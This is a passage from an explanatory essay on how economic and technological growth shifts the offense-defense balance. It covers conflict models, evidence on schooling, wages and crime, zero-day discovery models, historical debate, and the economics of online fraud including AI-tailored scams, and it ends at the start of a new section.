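The benefit may not be steady, at least between states. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states' welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as the advantage shifts towards attack, and then partly recovers. A modest improvement in defence could therefore leave them worse off if attack started with a large advantage.

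### When the level of wealth matters

In the pooled model, the level of wealth has no effect on the share of time the parties spend fighting. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) has the parties fight over the resource base itself, such as land, instead of the food it produces. A party that wins land has more to fight with later, so one side could take over the other if fighting is decisive.

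Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system with no authority above the parties. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum that the parties need to survive. Otherwise it turns into a hierarchy or a formless state that he calls "amorphy". Growth can help anarchy last by lifting a poor party above the minimum, although the parties may go on fighting.

Other models suggest that the first stages of growth increase arming or conflict. Caruso describes one by the economist Hugh Neary in which very poor parties do not arm, because weapons would win them too little to be worth the cost. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009), people can forage, which leaves nothing to steal, or grow corn, which thieves can take from a granary. As corn becomes more productive, people grow more of it and conflict rises. But conflict also wastes more, and once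 corn is productive enough, people can gain by committing some of their resources to protecting everyone's property.

In practice, valuable resources have led to property rights in some cases and more conflict in others. Boyce and Bruner cite the Montagnais of Labrador, who established property rights in beaver ponds when the fur trade made them valuable, and Nigeria, where the discovery of oil led to more conflict. In the California gold rush, miners at first protected one another's claims without help from the law. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, and the arrangement weakened as more miners left protection to others.

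Law and government probably explain much of the difference between these models and modern life. When *m* is 1, people in the pooled model spend half their resources on fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya put the world's military spending in 2023 at about 2.3 per cent of its output. Spending on police, locks and lawyers would add to that, but the total would still be far below half.

### Schooling, wages and crime

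In countries with working police and courts, the best evidence comes from changes to the prospects of people who might otherwise have offended. People who stay in school longer also differ from those who leave earlier in their families, health and patience, so simply comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of schooling. Researchers therefore look for reforms that required some people to stay longer.

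Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling in some municipalities before others. In *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist matched a large sample of Swedes to more than 30 years of crime records and compared people exposed to the reform with people who were not. The reform added 0.28 years of schooling for males and 0.16 for females. In the version of the study published in 2015, each extra year of schooling made a man about 7 per cent less likely to be convicted and about 15 per cent less likely to go to prison. Since the reform added only about a quarter of a year, it probably reduced the share of men with a conviction by about 2 per cent. The sons of the men it affected also had fewer convictions.

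Estimates from the United States are somewhat larger. In 2004, the economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used changes in states' school-leaving laws to estimate that a one-year increase in average schooling reduced arrests by about 11 per cent.

*Crime and education*, a review by Stephen Machin and Matteo Sandi, concludes that education reduces crime. It distinguishes two ways this could happen. Teenagers have less opportunity to steal while they are in class, which researchers call *incapacitation*, and those who learn more there may earn more later. Only the second is a case of growing capability making people less predatory. Prison records that cover decades of adult life are better evidence for it than a drop in teenage arrests during term time, but they cannot separate higher earnings from other lasting effects of school, such as different friends or more patience.

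Wages seem to affect crime too. In 2002 the economists Eric Gould, Bruce Weinberg and David Mustard compared American counties between 1979 and 1997, when the wages of men without a college education fell and then partly recovered. To isolate wage changes that crime had not caused, they used each area's mix of industries, since a national slump in steel, for example, hits steel towns hardest. They found that crime rose where these men's wages and job prospects worsened, and that wages explained more of the long-run trend in crime than unemployment did.

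All of these studies compare people or places whose prospects changed more with those whose prospects changed less. Raising the school-leaving age, for example, mostly affects those who would have left earliest, so it narrows the gap between them and everyone else. This is like raising the thief's wage in the bicycle example while the price of the bicycle stays the same. The studies are good evidence that better lawful options reduce crime, but they cannot show that crime would fall if everyone's productivity rose together.

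### Rich countries and a richer world

Comparisons between countries over two centuries come closer to testing that. In *Vote or Fight?*, Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021) studied when political parties try to take power by force instead of accepting an election result. They divided the years since 1815 into five-year periods and recorded whether each country had *fighting* in each one, counting failed coups but not regional civil wars. They then compared each country's income per head with that of the *frontier*, the most productive economy of the time.

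Fighting occurred in about 4 per cent of periods in countries near the income frontier, about 14 per cent in countries with a fifth of the frontier's income, and about 23 per cent in the poorest group, which had around a fiftieth.

Levine and colleagues attribute the pattern to the damage that fighting does. They compare a rich economy to a finely tuned engine, which a handful of sand will ruin, and a poor one to an engine already full of grit. People in an efficient economy therefore lose more, relative to what they have, when fighting breaks out. Levine and colleagues estimate that every $100 spent on soldiers causes about $2,000 of damage. In the pooled model, by contrast, fighting uses up time but destroys nothing.

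They measured income before the fighting began, so the results do not simply reflect those wars making countries poor. Earlier wars could still have made the countries poor, or bad government could have caused both the poverty and the fighting.

How much a winner can seize also matters. In countries that got at least 5 per cent of their income from oil and gas, fighting occurred in 21 per cent of periods, compared with the 12 per cent that their relative incomes would predict. A winner can seize oil wealth without needing anyone's skill or cooperation, so it raises the gain from fighting more than the cost.

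Average income at the frontier rose from about $8,100 in the years up to 1950 to about $37,400 afterwards, in constant dollars, yet fighting became no less common. If absolute wealth made people less willing to fight, fighting should have become much rarer. Many poor countries gained independence after 1950 and entered the data, which could have hidden a decline. Levine and colleagues checked for this by comparing countries at similar distances from the frontier in the two periods, and found similar rates of fighting. But the data up to 1950 include only 28 observations of countries with less than about a twelfth of the frontier's income, so the comparison is much weaker for the poorest countries.

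## How the offense-defense balance is defined and how it changes as both sides grow

Attackers and defenders usually get richer and better equipped together. As a town gets richer, its cyclists can buy stronger locks and its thieves can buy stronger grinders. Whether bicycles become safer depends on whether the better locks or the better grinders have the larger effect. Scholars of war have argued for about fifty years over how to make the same comparison between armies.

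### From easier attacks to a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition of the offense-defense balance in 1978. The offense has the advantage when an army can destroy its enemy and take territory more easily than it can defend its own. Jervis wanted to explain why states that only want to be safe may still fight. If attacking is easier, a government that waits for its neighbor to move may lose everything, so even a peaceful government has a reason to strike early. Both sides have little to fear when defending is easier, because they can fortify their positions instead.

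Saying that attack is "easier" than defense is ambiguous, as *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out. It can mean that money spent on attacking achieves more than money spent on defending, or that moving first is an advantage. Most later writers have used the first meaning. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment at which the attacker wins. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

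Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also define the balance as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their definition is worded much like Lynn-Jones's, but the two differ when budgets grow. Lynn-Jones treats the ratio as a fixed property of the conflict, so an attacker who needs $3 million against a defender's $1 million must need $6 million against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what a particular defender has deployed, so it could be 3:1 against a small army and 5:1 against a large one.

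Under both definitions, an attack either succeeds or fails. This fits capturing a city better than stealing data, where a hacker may get only some of the files or have a one in three chance of getting any.

### A general form and two measures

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from something more general:

*E*[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, *S* is a measure of how well the attack goes, and *E*[*S*] is its expected value. *F* is a contest success function, but unlike the one in the farming model, it can depend on more than the ratio of the two investments, so Garfinkel and Dafoe can ask what happens when both sides double theirs.

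Investment can mean money, capability or the sacrifice each side makes. The choice of measure matters when tools improve. If a new program triples the number of software flaws a hacker finds in a day, his investment triples when measured by capability but stays the same when measured by days of work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe then define two measures of the balance. *Ratio-for-success* fixes the result and asks what it costs. It divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker an expected success of *S**:

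*D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S**}

A higher number means an easier attack. This turns Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio upside down, so their 3:1 becomes one third.

*Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the relative budgets and asks how well the attacker does. If the defender invests *R** times as much as the attacker, the measure is

*F*(*D*/*R**, *D*)

A bank with a security budget of £1 million could measure the offense-defense balance by how much a gang must spend to have an even chance of getting in, or by the chance that a gang with £1 million would get in.

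Technology can change the offense-defense balance in several ways. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did with hacking. It can change *F*, as machine guns did by making the same number of soldiers much harder to dislodge. Or it can leave *F* unchanged and increase *A* and *D*, by making people richer or their tools cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have neglected this last possibility, and that it matters more as conflict becomes automated, because copying a program costs far less than training another soldier.

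### Why there is no single balance

The function *F* depends on what the attacker wants, how the attack works and who is involved. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance. Writers who describe how "the" balance has moved over the centuries usually mean the balance for European states trying to take one another's territory.

The term has even more meanings in computer security, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several. Some people judge the balance by spending, and infer that attackers have the advantage if defenders spend more. Others consider the damage attacks do, the leverage they give a weak state over a strong one, or the inconvenience of having to remember many passwords. These measures can lead to different conclusions, and even spending is hard to measure, since published estimates of the cost of an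 offensive operation differ by a factor of up to a million.

A teenager with a downloaded program, a ransomware gang and a state intelligence service face very different obstacles even when they attack the same hospital. Lohn collected nine common arguments that hackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and some of the arguments on one side are nearly the reverse of those on the other. For example, an attacker needs only one way in, but may then have to get past every other layer of defence without anyone noticing.

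Lohn concludes that defining a single offense-defense balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether a given change favors defense. This is sensible, but the answer depends on which goal and which people are being considered. For example, a bank that tightens its own systems may lead thieves to target its customers instead.

In 2026 the blog The Course Correct used invented countries to argue against a single offense-defense balance. The invader has the same weapons in each example, but the amount it must spend relative to the defender changes. Suppose a flat country wants to seize half of its mountainous neighbour and must spend three times as much as the neighbour spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1 in the defender's favour. If the flat country wants all of its neighbour's territory, the neighbour's small population must spread out thinly to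 defend it, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. Against another country with a long, exposed coast, the invader might need to spend only half as much as the defender.

The ratio also changes when the countries swap roles. If the mountain country attacks the plains, it might need to spend only a sixth of what the flat country spends on defence. The flat country must then outspend its neighbour three to one to attack but six to one to defend itself, so it has a reason to strike first even though attacking is expensive. Multiplying the two ratios, 3/1 × 1/6, gives a *compound balance* of 1/2. A value below one means both countries do relatively better by attacking.

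Now suppose the flat country fortifies its borders, so that the mountain country has to match its spending for an attack to succeed. The compound balance rises to 3/1, and both have reason not to attack. But the coastal country has a secret stock of germ weapons, which it has never used for fear that the infection would come back across the border, and the new fortifications remove that fear. The example is contrived, and the essay leaves open how to combine several balances into one for a whole region. Still, it gives a good reason not to call a technology "defensive" without asking who will use it and against whom.

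The compound balance matters only where either side might attack. In theft, fraud and terrorism by individuals, it is usually clear who attacks and who defends, so one ratio for each goal and method is enough.

Similar conditions apply in real wars. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's framework to Taiwan. They argue that drones could help Taiwan resist an invasion by wearing down the attacker and disrupting its supplies, provided Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its tactics to them.

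### A model of finding software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's clearest example of how a balance changes with growth involves *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows.

In the model, a program contains *N* flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. The attacker and the defender search independently, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and the attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has also found. The expected number of zero-days is

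*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Since the searches are independent, the defender has missed the same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
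|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Even if both sides remain equally good at finding flaws as they improve, the attacker does better until each side can find half the flaws, and worse after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

The other measure is the effort an attacker needs for a given success. To expect to find one zero-day, the attacker needs 10/(10 − *D*) units, where *D* is the defender's units. If the defender hires more people and goes from 2 units to 5 and then 8, the attacker needs 1.25 units, then 2, then 5. Every increase on the defender's side makes the attack harder, which is the assumption behind the harder-targets argument.

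The effect is different if the growth comes from a better tool that both sides use. Suppose the defender always spends two days searching, and a day's work at first finds one flaw. The attacker then needs 1.25 days to expect to find one zero-day. If a new tool finds flaws two and a half times as fast, the defender finds five, and the attacker needs the equivalent of two days' work at the original speed, which now takes 0.8 days. With a tool four times as fast as the original, the attacker again needs 1.25 days, and at four and a half times, about 2.2 days. With any faster tool, the attacker can't expect to find even one zero-day, however long they search. A shared improvement in tools can therefore make attacks easier for years before it makes them harder.

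Where real software lies on this curve is an empirical question. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders are unlikely to find the same flaws as attackers, so their searches do little to deprive attackers of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study they knew of, published by RAND in 2017, supported this argument but did not settle the question. In the model, the two sides rarely find the same flaws when both have discovered only a small share of them. If Rescorla was right, software in those years was on the part of the curve where equal growth helps attackers. AI tools that search for flaws have since moved both sides along the curve.

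### Why the advantage turns

The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. The front has ten places to attack, each with room for one division, and the defender destroys two attacking soldiers for each one it loses. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has two divisions, the attacker gets 1.2 divisions through the line. If each has four, 0.8 get through, and if each has five, none do. More complicated models, with several dozen parameters, have produced the same rise and fall.

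The reason in both cases is that a target can be attacked at only a limited number of points, which together make up its *attack surface*. When both sides are weak, most points have little or no protection, and extra resources help the attacker exploit these gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *gap exploitation*. As the defender approaches full coverage, or *defensive saturation*, the gaps close and the attacker has fewer places to use extra resources. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border. France had not extended the line along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defence might have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

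They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- *Local defence superiority*: the attacker gets almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to gain something substantial at one or more points.
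- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

A house roughly fits the description. A deadlock on the front door does little good if the kitchen window is open, and an unprotected window matters more to a burglar when it is the only one left. This may be part of why combinations of locks worked so much better than single devices in the British burglary data.

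A warship under missile attack may not fit this pattern. Suppose the crew fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and twenty in an attack of a hundred. A ship that can survive two hits may not survive twenty. A solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but the interceptors would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to keep favouring the attacker. They think defensive drones might do better because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

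### What breaks the pattern

The favourable half of the curve depends on the defender growing too. If both sides start at 5 units and only the attacker doubles, the expected number of zero-days rises from 2.5 to 5. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this concern to organisations that are slow to adopt new technology and may face attackers who are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason the gap could persist. Operators of critical systems need reliable tools, and AI tools lack standard quality assurance methods, whereas attackers can tolerate tools that often fail.

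Growth favours the defender more than the basic model suggests if both sides find the same flaws, which may happen when they use similar tools. If their findings overlap completely, an attacker who puts in no more effort than the defender gains nothing, however much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation could increase the overlap, which would offset some or all of the attacker's early gains.

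After finding a flaw, the defender also has to fix it without breaking a working system or taking it offline for too long. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) identifies this as a limit on what defenders can gain by using AI to attack their own systems. The limit has a large effect in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws never falls as both sides' efforts grow equally. At efforts of 2, 5, 8 and 10, it is 1.8, 3.75, 4.8 and 5. Equal growth eventually favours the defender only if it repairs more than half of the flaws it finds.

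The model also assumes that nobody writes new code. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, drop this assumption. In their model, new flaws appear at a rate γ. The defender discovers each one after a random delay, at a rate δ, and puts it in a queue for repair. Repairs take place at a rate μ, so the spare capacity is μ − γ. Meanwhile every attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a rate λ, and leaves after exploiting it, at a rate θ. The number of attackers on an open flaw therefore tends to grow at the rate λ − θ. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

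λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

The chance that a flaw is still open shrinks exponentially with time, but the number of attackers exploiting it may grow exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than the chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time are exploited so many times that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit, though most flaws may still see few attacks. A defender with fast repairs and slow discovery is no safer from this than one with slow repairs and fast discovery. Cosandal and colleagues show that a defender with a fixed total capacity to divide between discovery and repair does best when the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity.

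They also give an example in which AI multiplies offensive and defensive capabilities by the same factor and the defender still loses control, because the growth in attackers overtakes discovery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ is 4 a week, θ is 3 and δ is 2. The number of attackers grows at a rate of λ − θ = 1, which is slower than the discovery rate of 2. If AI doubles λ and δ but leaves θ unchanged, the growth rate rises to 5 and the discovery rate only to 4. This result depends on attackers continuing to join. In a second version of the model, their interest fades as the flaw ages, and the average stays finite. Since the world has a limited number of hackers, the infinite average is best read as a sign that things would get much worse, not as a forecast.

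New code can also enlarge the attack surface as fast as the defender learns to cover it. Suppose the number of flaws doubles every time both sides double their effort. With 10 flaws and 2 units of effort each, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. This rises to 3.2 with 20 flaws and 4 units, and to 6.4 with 40 flaws and 8 units. The defender finds a fifth of the flaws each time and never comes close to finding them all. In a comment on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023), Marcel D described a simulation with a similar result. On a very large attack surface, multiplying both budgets helped only the attacker, because the defender almost never checked the places the attacker checked. He had not verified the simulation thoroughly and offered it as an aid to intuition.

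Whether growth eventually favours defenders of software depends largely on whether they can find and repair flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same point, and say that defenders would gain a decisive advantage if they ever managed this.

### Whether technology has changed the balance before

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argues that several centuries of growth have had very little effect on the offense-defense balance. That is surprising if the balance can swing this far as both sides grow. His main evidence is that deaths in war per head of population varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. He asks what theory of the balance could explain why the death rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and air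 strikes.

Tabarrok's other evidence comes from computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and terrorists now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had produced by then. Yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the internet economy. The American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with the growth of the overall and online economies. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

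Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to keep other people out of his own computer. A technology that makes invading easier than defending therefore helps each state take land but makes it harder to hold, and may leave the balance of power much as it was. Tabarrok still expects AI to have large effects, but he expects them to look more like the industrial revolution than like small terrorist groups destroying whole countries, and he thinks anyone who predicts otherwise needs a lot of evidence.

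#### What war deaths measure

Critics have objected most to the chart. In a reply to the essay, Ben Stewart points out that many things besides the balance affect how many people die in wars. The theory does not predict whether a shift in the balance should raise or lower deaths. Wars may be more frequent but shorter when conquest is easy, and rarer but longer when defence is strong. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage, and millions died partly because neither side could break through. How many deaths a government will accept before it gives up probably matters at least as much as its weapons.

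If easy conquest leads to fewer and larger states, the share of land held by the largest states can give the opposite impression, of a huge shift towards offence. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 per cent. But this measure is no more reliable than war deaths, because better roads, writing and larger populations also let governments rule more land.

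Even with a perfect measure of the balance, we could not predict how much harm to expect, since a further shift towards attack can leave states better off in the model by Bressler and colleagues. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that the balance explains much about how great powers behave. He argues that they always face the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and that they almost always respond by competing. Beliefs about the balance may also matter more than the balance itself. Matthew Rendall, another of Tabarrok's critics, cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's view that wars become more likely when governments think attack has the advantage, whether or not it does. Rendall suspects that such beliefs matter less for hacking, because a government loses so little from a failed cyberattack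 that it can simply try one.

#### Castles, cannon and adaptation

Stewart also thinks Tabarrok has skipped the obvious examples. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could knock down their walls. Trenches stopped infantry, and tanks later helped armies cross them. These technologies seem to have greatly changed the balance for taking territory, in both directions. Stewart accepts that such changes need not have much effect on how often states fight or how many people die, but he rejects the inference that the changes did not happen.

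Both could be true because people adapt. When a new weapon threatens something valuable, its owner will pay for any protection that costs less than the expected loss. The shift then appears in spending on fortifications, or in the journeys and investments people forgo, while the number of deaths may barely change. This especially weakens Tabarrok's evidence from computing. Companies put their business online only if they expect to protect most of it, so the share they lose to hackers could stay modest whether defence was easy or hard. If defence had been much harder, less business would be online. Governments also keep most of their hacking secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who is winning.

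Adaptation also takes time. One commenter on the essay cites the Mongols, whose superior logistics put them ahead for about 60 years. A long-run average hides such periods, and a city the Mongols had already destroyed did not benefit when its neighbours' defences eventually recovered.

Fin Moorhouse, in another reply, describes how faster technology could make a harmless delay dangerous. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, while defenders need 10 days to repair it, five for the technical work and five for managers to approve the change. If technology makes all the technical work ten times faster but approval still takes five days, attackers need three days and defenders need five and a half. The defenders now finish too late, even though technical work sped up equally on both sides. Moorhouse was not sure he believed this account of cybersecurity, but it shows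 that a long period of stability can end suddenly, because the approval delay does no visible harm until attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders repair it.

#### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok's explanation for stability works best for states and professional criminals, who have territory, money or secrets of their own to protect. It works badly for people determined to cause harm because, as the computer scientist Wei Dai notes, a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. David Manheim concludes that if the need to defend has kept the balance stable, we should worry more about weapons whose users may have no such need.

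The historical record also contains little evidence about such people, because so few people have had the means. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the example of nuclear weapons far larger than any yet built, or designed to spread as much radioactive contamination as possible. Physicists consider them feasible, but a government has little use for them because it would have to live with the effects. Gwern argues that only the nuclear powers were ever in a position to consider building them, so the relevant number of cases is probably below ten. The fact that none of the billions of people who have lived has done anything of the kind is therefore little reassurance.

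## Online fraud and the falling cost of tailored attacks

A car thief has to go to the car, but an online fraudster can work from another country. This makes fraud the most serious challenge to the claim that opportunistic harm falls as people become more capable. Distance lowers the fraudster's risk, because police in London cannot easily arrest someone in Cambodia, and a false name lowers it further. Automation also lets a fraudster send a thousand emails in little more time than it takes to send one, while a burglar who tries a thousand doors has to walk to each house.

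In routine activity theory, a theft requires the thief and the target to be in the same place, and the internet has largely removed that condition. It has also put more money within thieves' reach. People once had to visit a bank branch to withdraw their savings. Now they can send the money abroad from a phone, and so can a thief who gets their password.

### Why most careless people escape

Online attacks are cheap, yet most people lose nothing to them in a given year, including many who choose weak passwords and ignore security advice. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who has picked one victim and will keep trying will find the weakest point in any defence, as security engineers often assume. But someone who attacks a million people at once needs a method that makes money on average. Trying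 a dog's name as the password may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) sets a condition much like Becker's inequality for theft. The average gain per attempt, counting failures, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money.

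Attackers can keep costs low by treating every target the same way. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of people attacked barely raises the total cost. The standard example is mass *phishing*, in which a fraudster sends millions of people the same fake bank message. Such attacks reach nearly everyone, so defenders notice them quickly. Tailoring an attack to each person takes new work every time, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Some frauds combine the two approaches, such as the Nigerian prince scam, in which fraudsters email millions of people and then spend days or weeks persuading the few who answer.

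Tailoring an attack to its target makes it more likely to succeed, but the gains have to make up for the time spent on people who never pay. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that tailored attacks therefore make sense only against people with far more than average to lose, and only if the attacker can identify them. Most people never face such an attack, even if they are careless.

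The attacker also has to guess who will fall for the story. If one person in 10,000 would pay, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. Herley's figures imply that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Many people who would be profitable to defraud are safe because attackers can't identify them. Herley uses the same idea in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) to explain why scam emails are so implausible. An absurd story puts off people who would have replied, taken up the scammer's time and then backed out.

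Even a successful attacker may struggle to get the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need *money mules*, who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that thieves run short of mules long before they run short of stolen passwords, which would explain why a password sells for a tiny fraction of the balance in the account it opens.

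### When tailoring costs 50 cents

Herley's argument depends on tailoring taking a lot of work. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) expected it to take less. They argued that scammers already get enough replies but are limited by the work of persuading the people who reply. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once.

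The cost of a tailored approach helps determine which people are worth targeting. Suppose such an approach succeeds with one person in a hundred. A person is then worth approaching if the fraudster could take more than a hundred times what the approach costs.

| Amount the fraudster could take | People | Average gain per attempt | Worth it at $50? | Worth it at $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 300,000 | $0.20 | No | No |
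| $200 | 500,000 | $2 | No | Yes |
| $2,000 | 190,000 | $20 | No | Yes |
| $20,000 | 10,000 | $200 | Yes | Yes |

Cutting the cost of an approach from $50 to $0.50 raises the number of people worth attacking from 10,000 to 700,000, the number of victims from 100 to 7,000, and the total stolen from $2 million to $6.8 million. The additional victims lose about $700 each on average, so most of the newly exposed people were previously safe because they had too little to steal.

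The fraudster also no longer needs to know who has money. If each attempt cost $50, he would lose about $43 per person by approaching all million people. At $0.50, he would make about $6.36 per person, and his total profit would be almost as high as if he could see everyone's bank balance.

Lower costs also make it easier to find susceptible people. If each success brings in $1,000, an attacker who spends $50 per attempt needs one success in 20 to break even, but an attacker who spends $0.50 needs only one in 2,000. If one person in 10,000 is susceptible, the first attacker has to pick targets by a sign that is 500 times as common among susceptible people as in the whole population. For the second attacker, the sign only has to be five times as common. The same may be true of attacks on software. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who argue that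 cheaper attacks would make thousands of little-used programs worth attacking.

The example overstates the fraudster's profit because it ignores the cost of collecting the money. Suppose money mules and fees take $180 out of every successful fraud. A victim with $200 then yields only $20, or 20 cents per attempt, which is less than the 50 cents a tailored message costs. The number of people worth attacking falls from 700,000 to 200,000, even though the message costs the same as before.

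### Fraud beside theft and violence

The latest crime survey results for England and Wales from the ONS show fraud rising while other common crimes have fallen:

| | Incidents, year to June 2026 | About a decade earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.5 million | 3.4 million (2016–17) | +34% |
| Theft | 2.7 million | 3.7 million (2015–16) | −27% |
| Violence | 939,000 | 1.5 million (2015–16) | −36% |
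| Computer misuse | 817,000 | 1.8 million (2016–17) | −54% |

Fraud now makes up almost half of the survey's headline total of 9.7 million incidents, and it rose by 11 per cent in the last year. The survey leaves out fraud against businesses.

Computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, has more than halved since 2016–17, despite a 23 per cent rise in the last year. Better technical security may therefore reduce crime online too, but a fraudster can often get around it by persuading the owner to hand over the money. Persuasion cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 2.8 million of the frauds involved bank and credit accounts, and a criminal who has someone's card details may not need to persuade them.

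American figures give more detail on financial losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses at $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024 and about five times as much as in 2020. Fraud accounted for 85 per cent of the total, and fake investments alone for $8.6 billion. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, investment scams also caused the largest losses in reports to the Federal Trade Commission, at $7.9 billion.

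Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about phishing fell by 36 per cent and complaints about investment fraud rose by 84 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect from Schneier and Raghavan's argument, since investment fraud takes weeks of conversation. But the fraudsters have another source of cheap labour. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. The complaint figures are also an unreliable measure of trends. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose almost seventeenfold over the same period, even though the total fell, which suggests a change in how people report these crimes or how the FBI classifies them.

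Cryptocurrency has probably made the need for money mules less of a limit on theft. Banks cannot reverse cryptocurrency payments, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses.

#### AI's share of the losses

The 2025 report is the first to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364, about 2 per cent of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. The 4 per cent is best read as the share of losses in which somebody noticed or suspected AI. The true share could be much higher, because a victim who spent weeks chatting with a scammer may not know that a machine wrote the messages. But some complaints may mention AI for other reasons, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

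One year of data cannot show a trend, but overall reported losses were rising quickly before ChatGPT. They more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. AI may have helped losses double again by 2025, but fraud had already been growing just as fast without it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI-assisted scams well documented but says that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited.

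### Experiments with AI-written and AI-voiced deception

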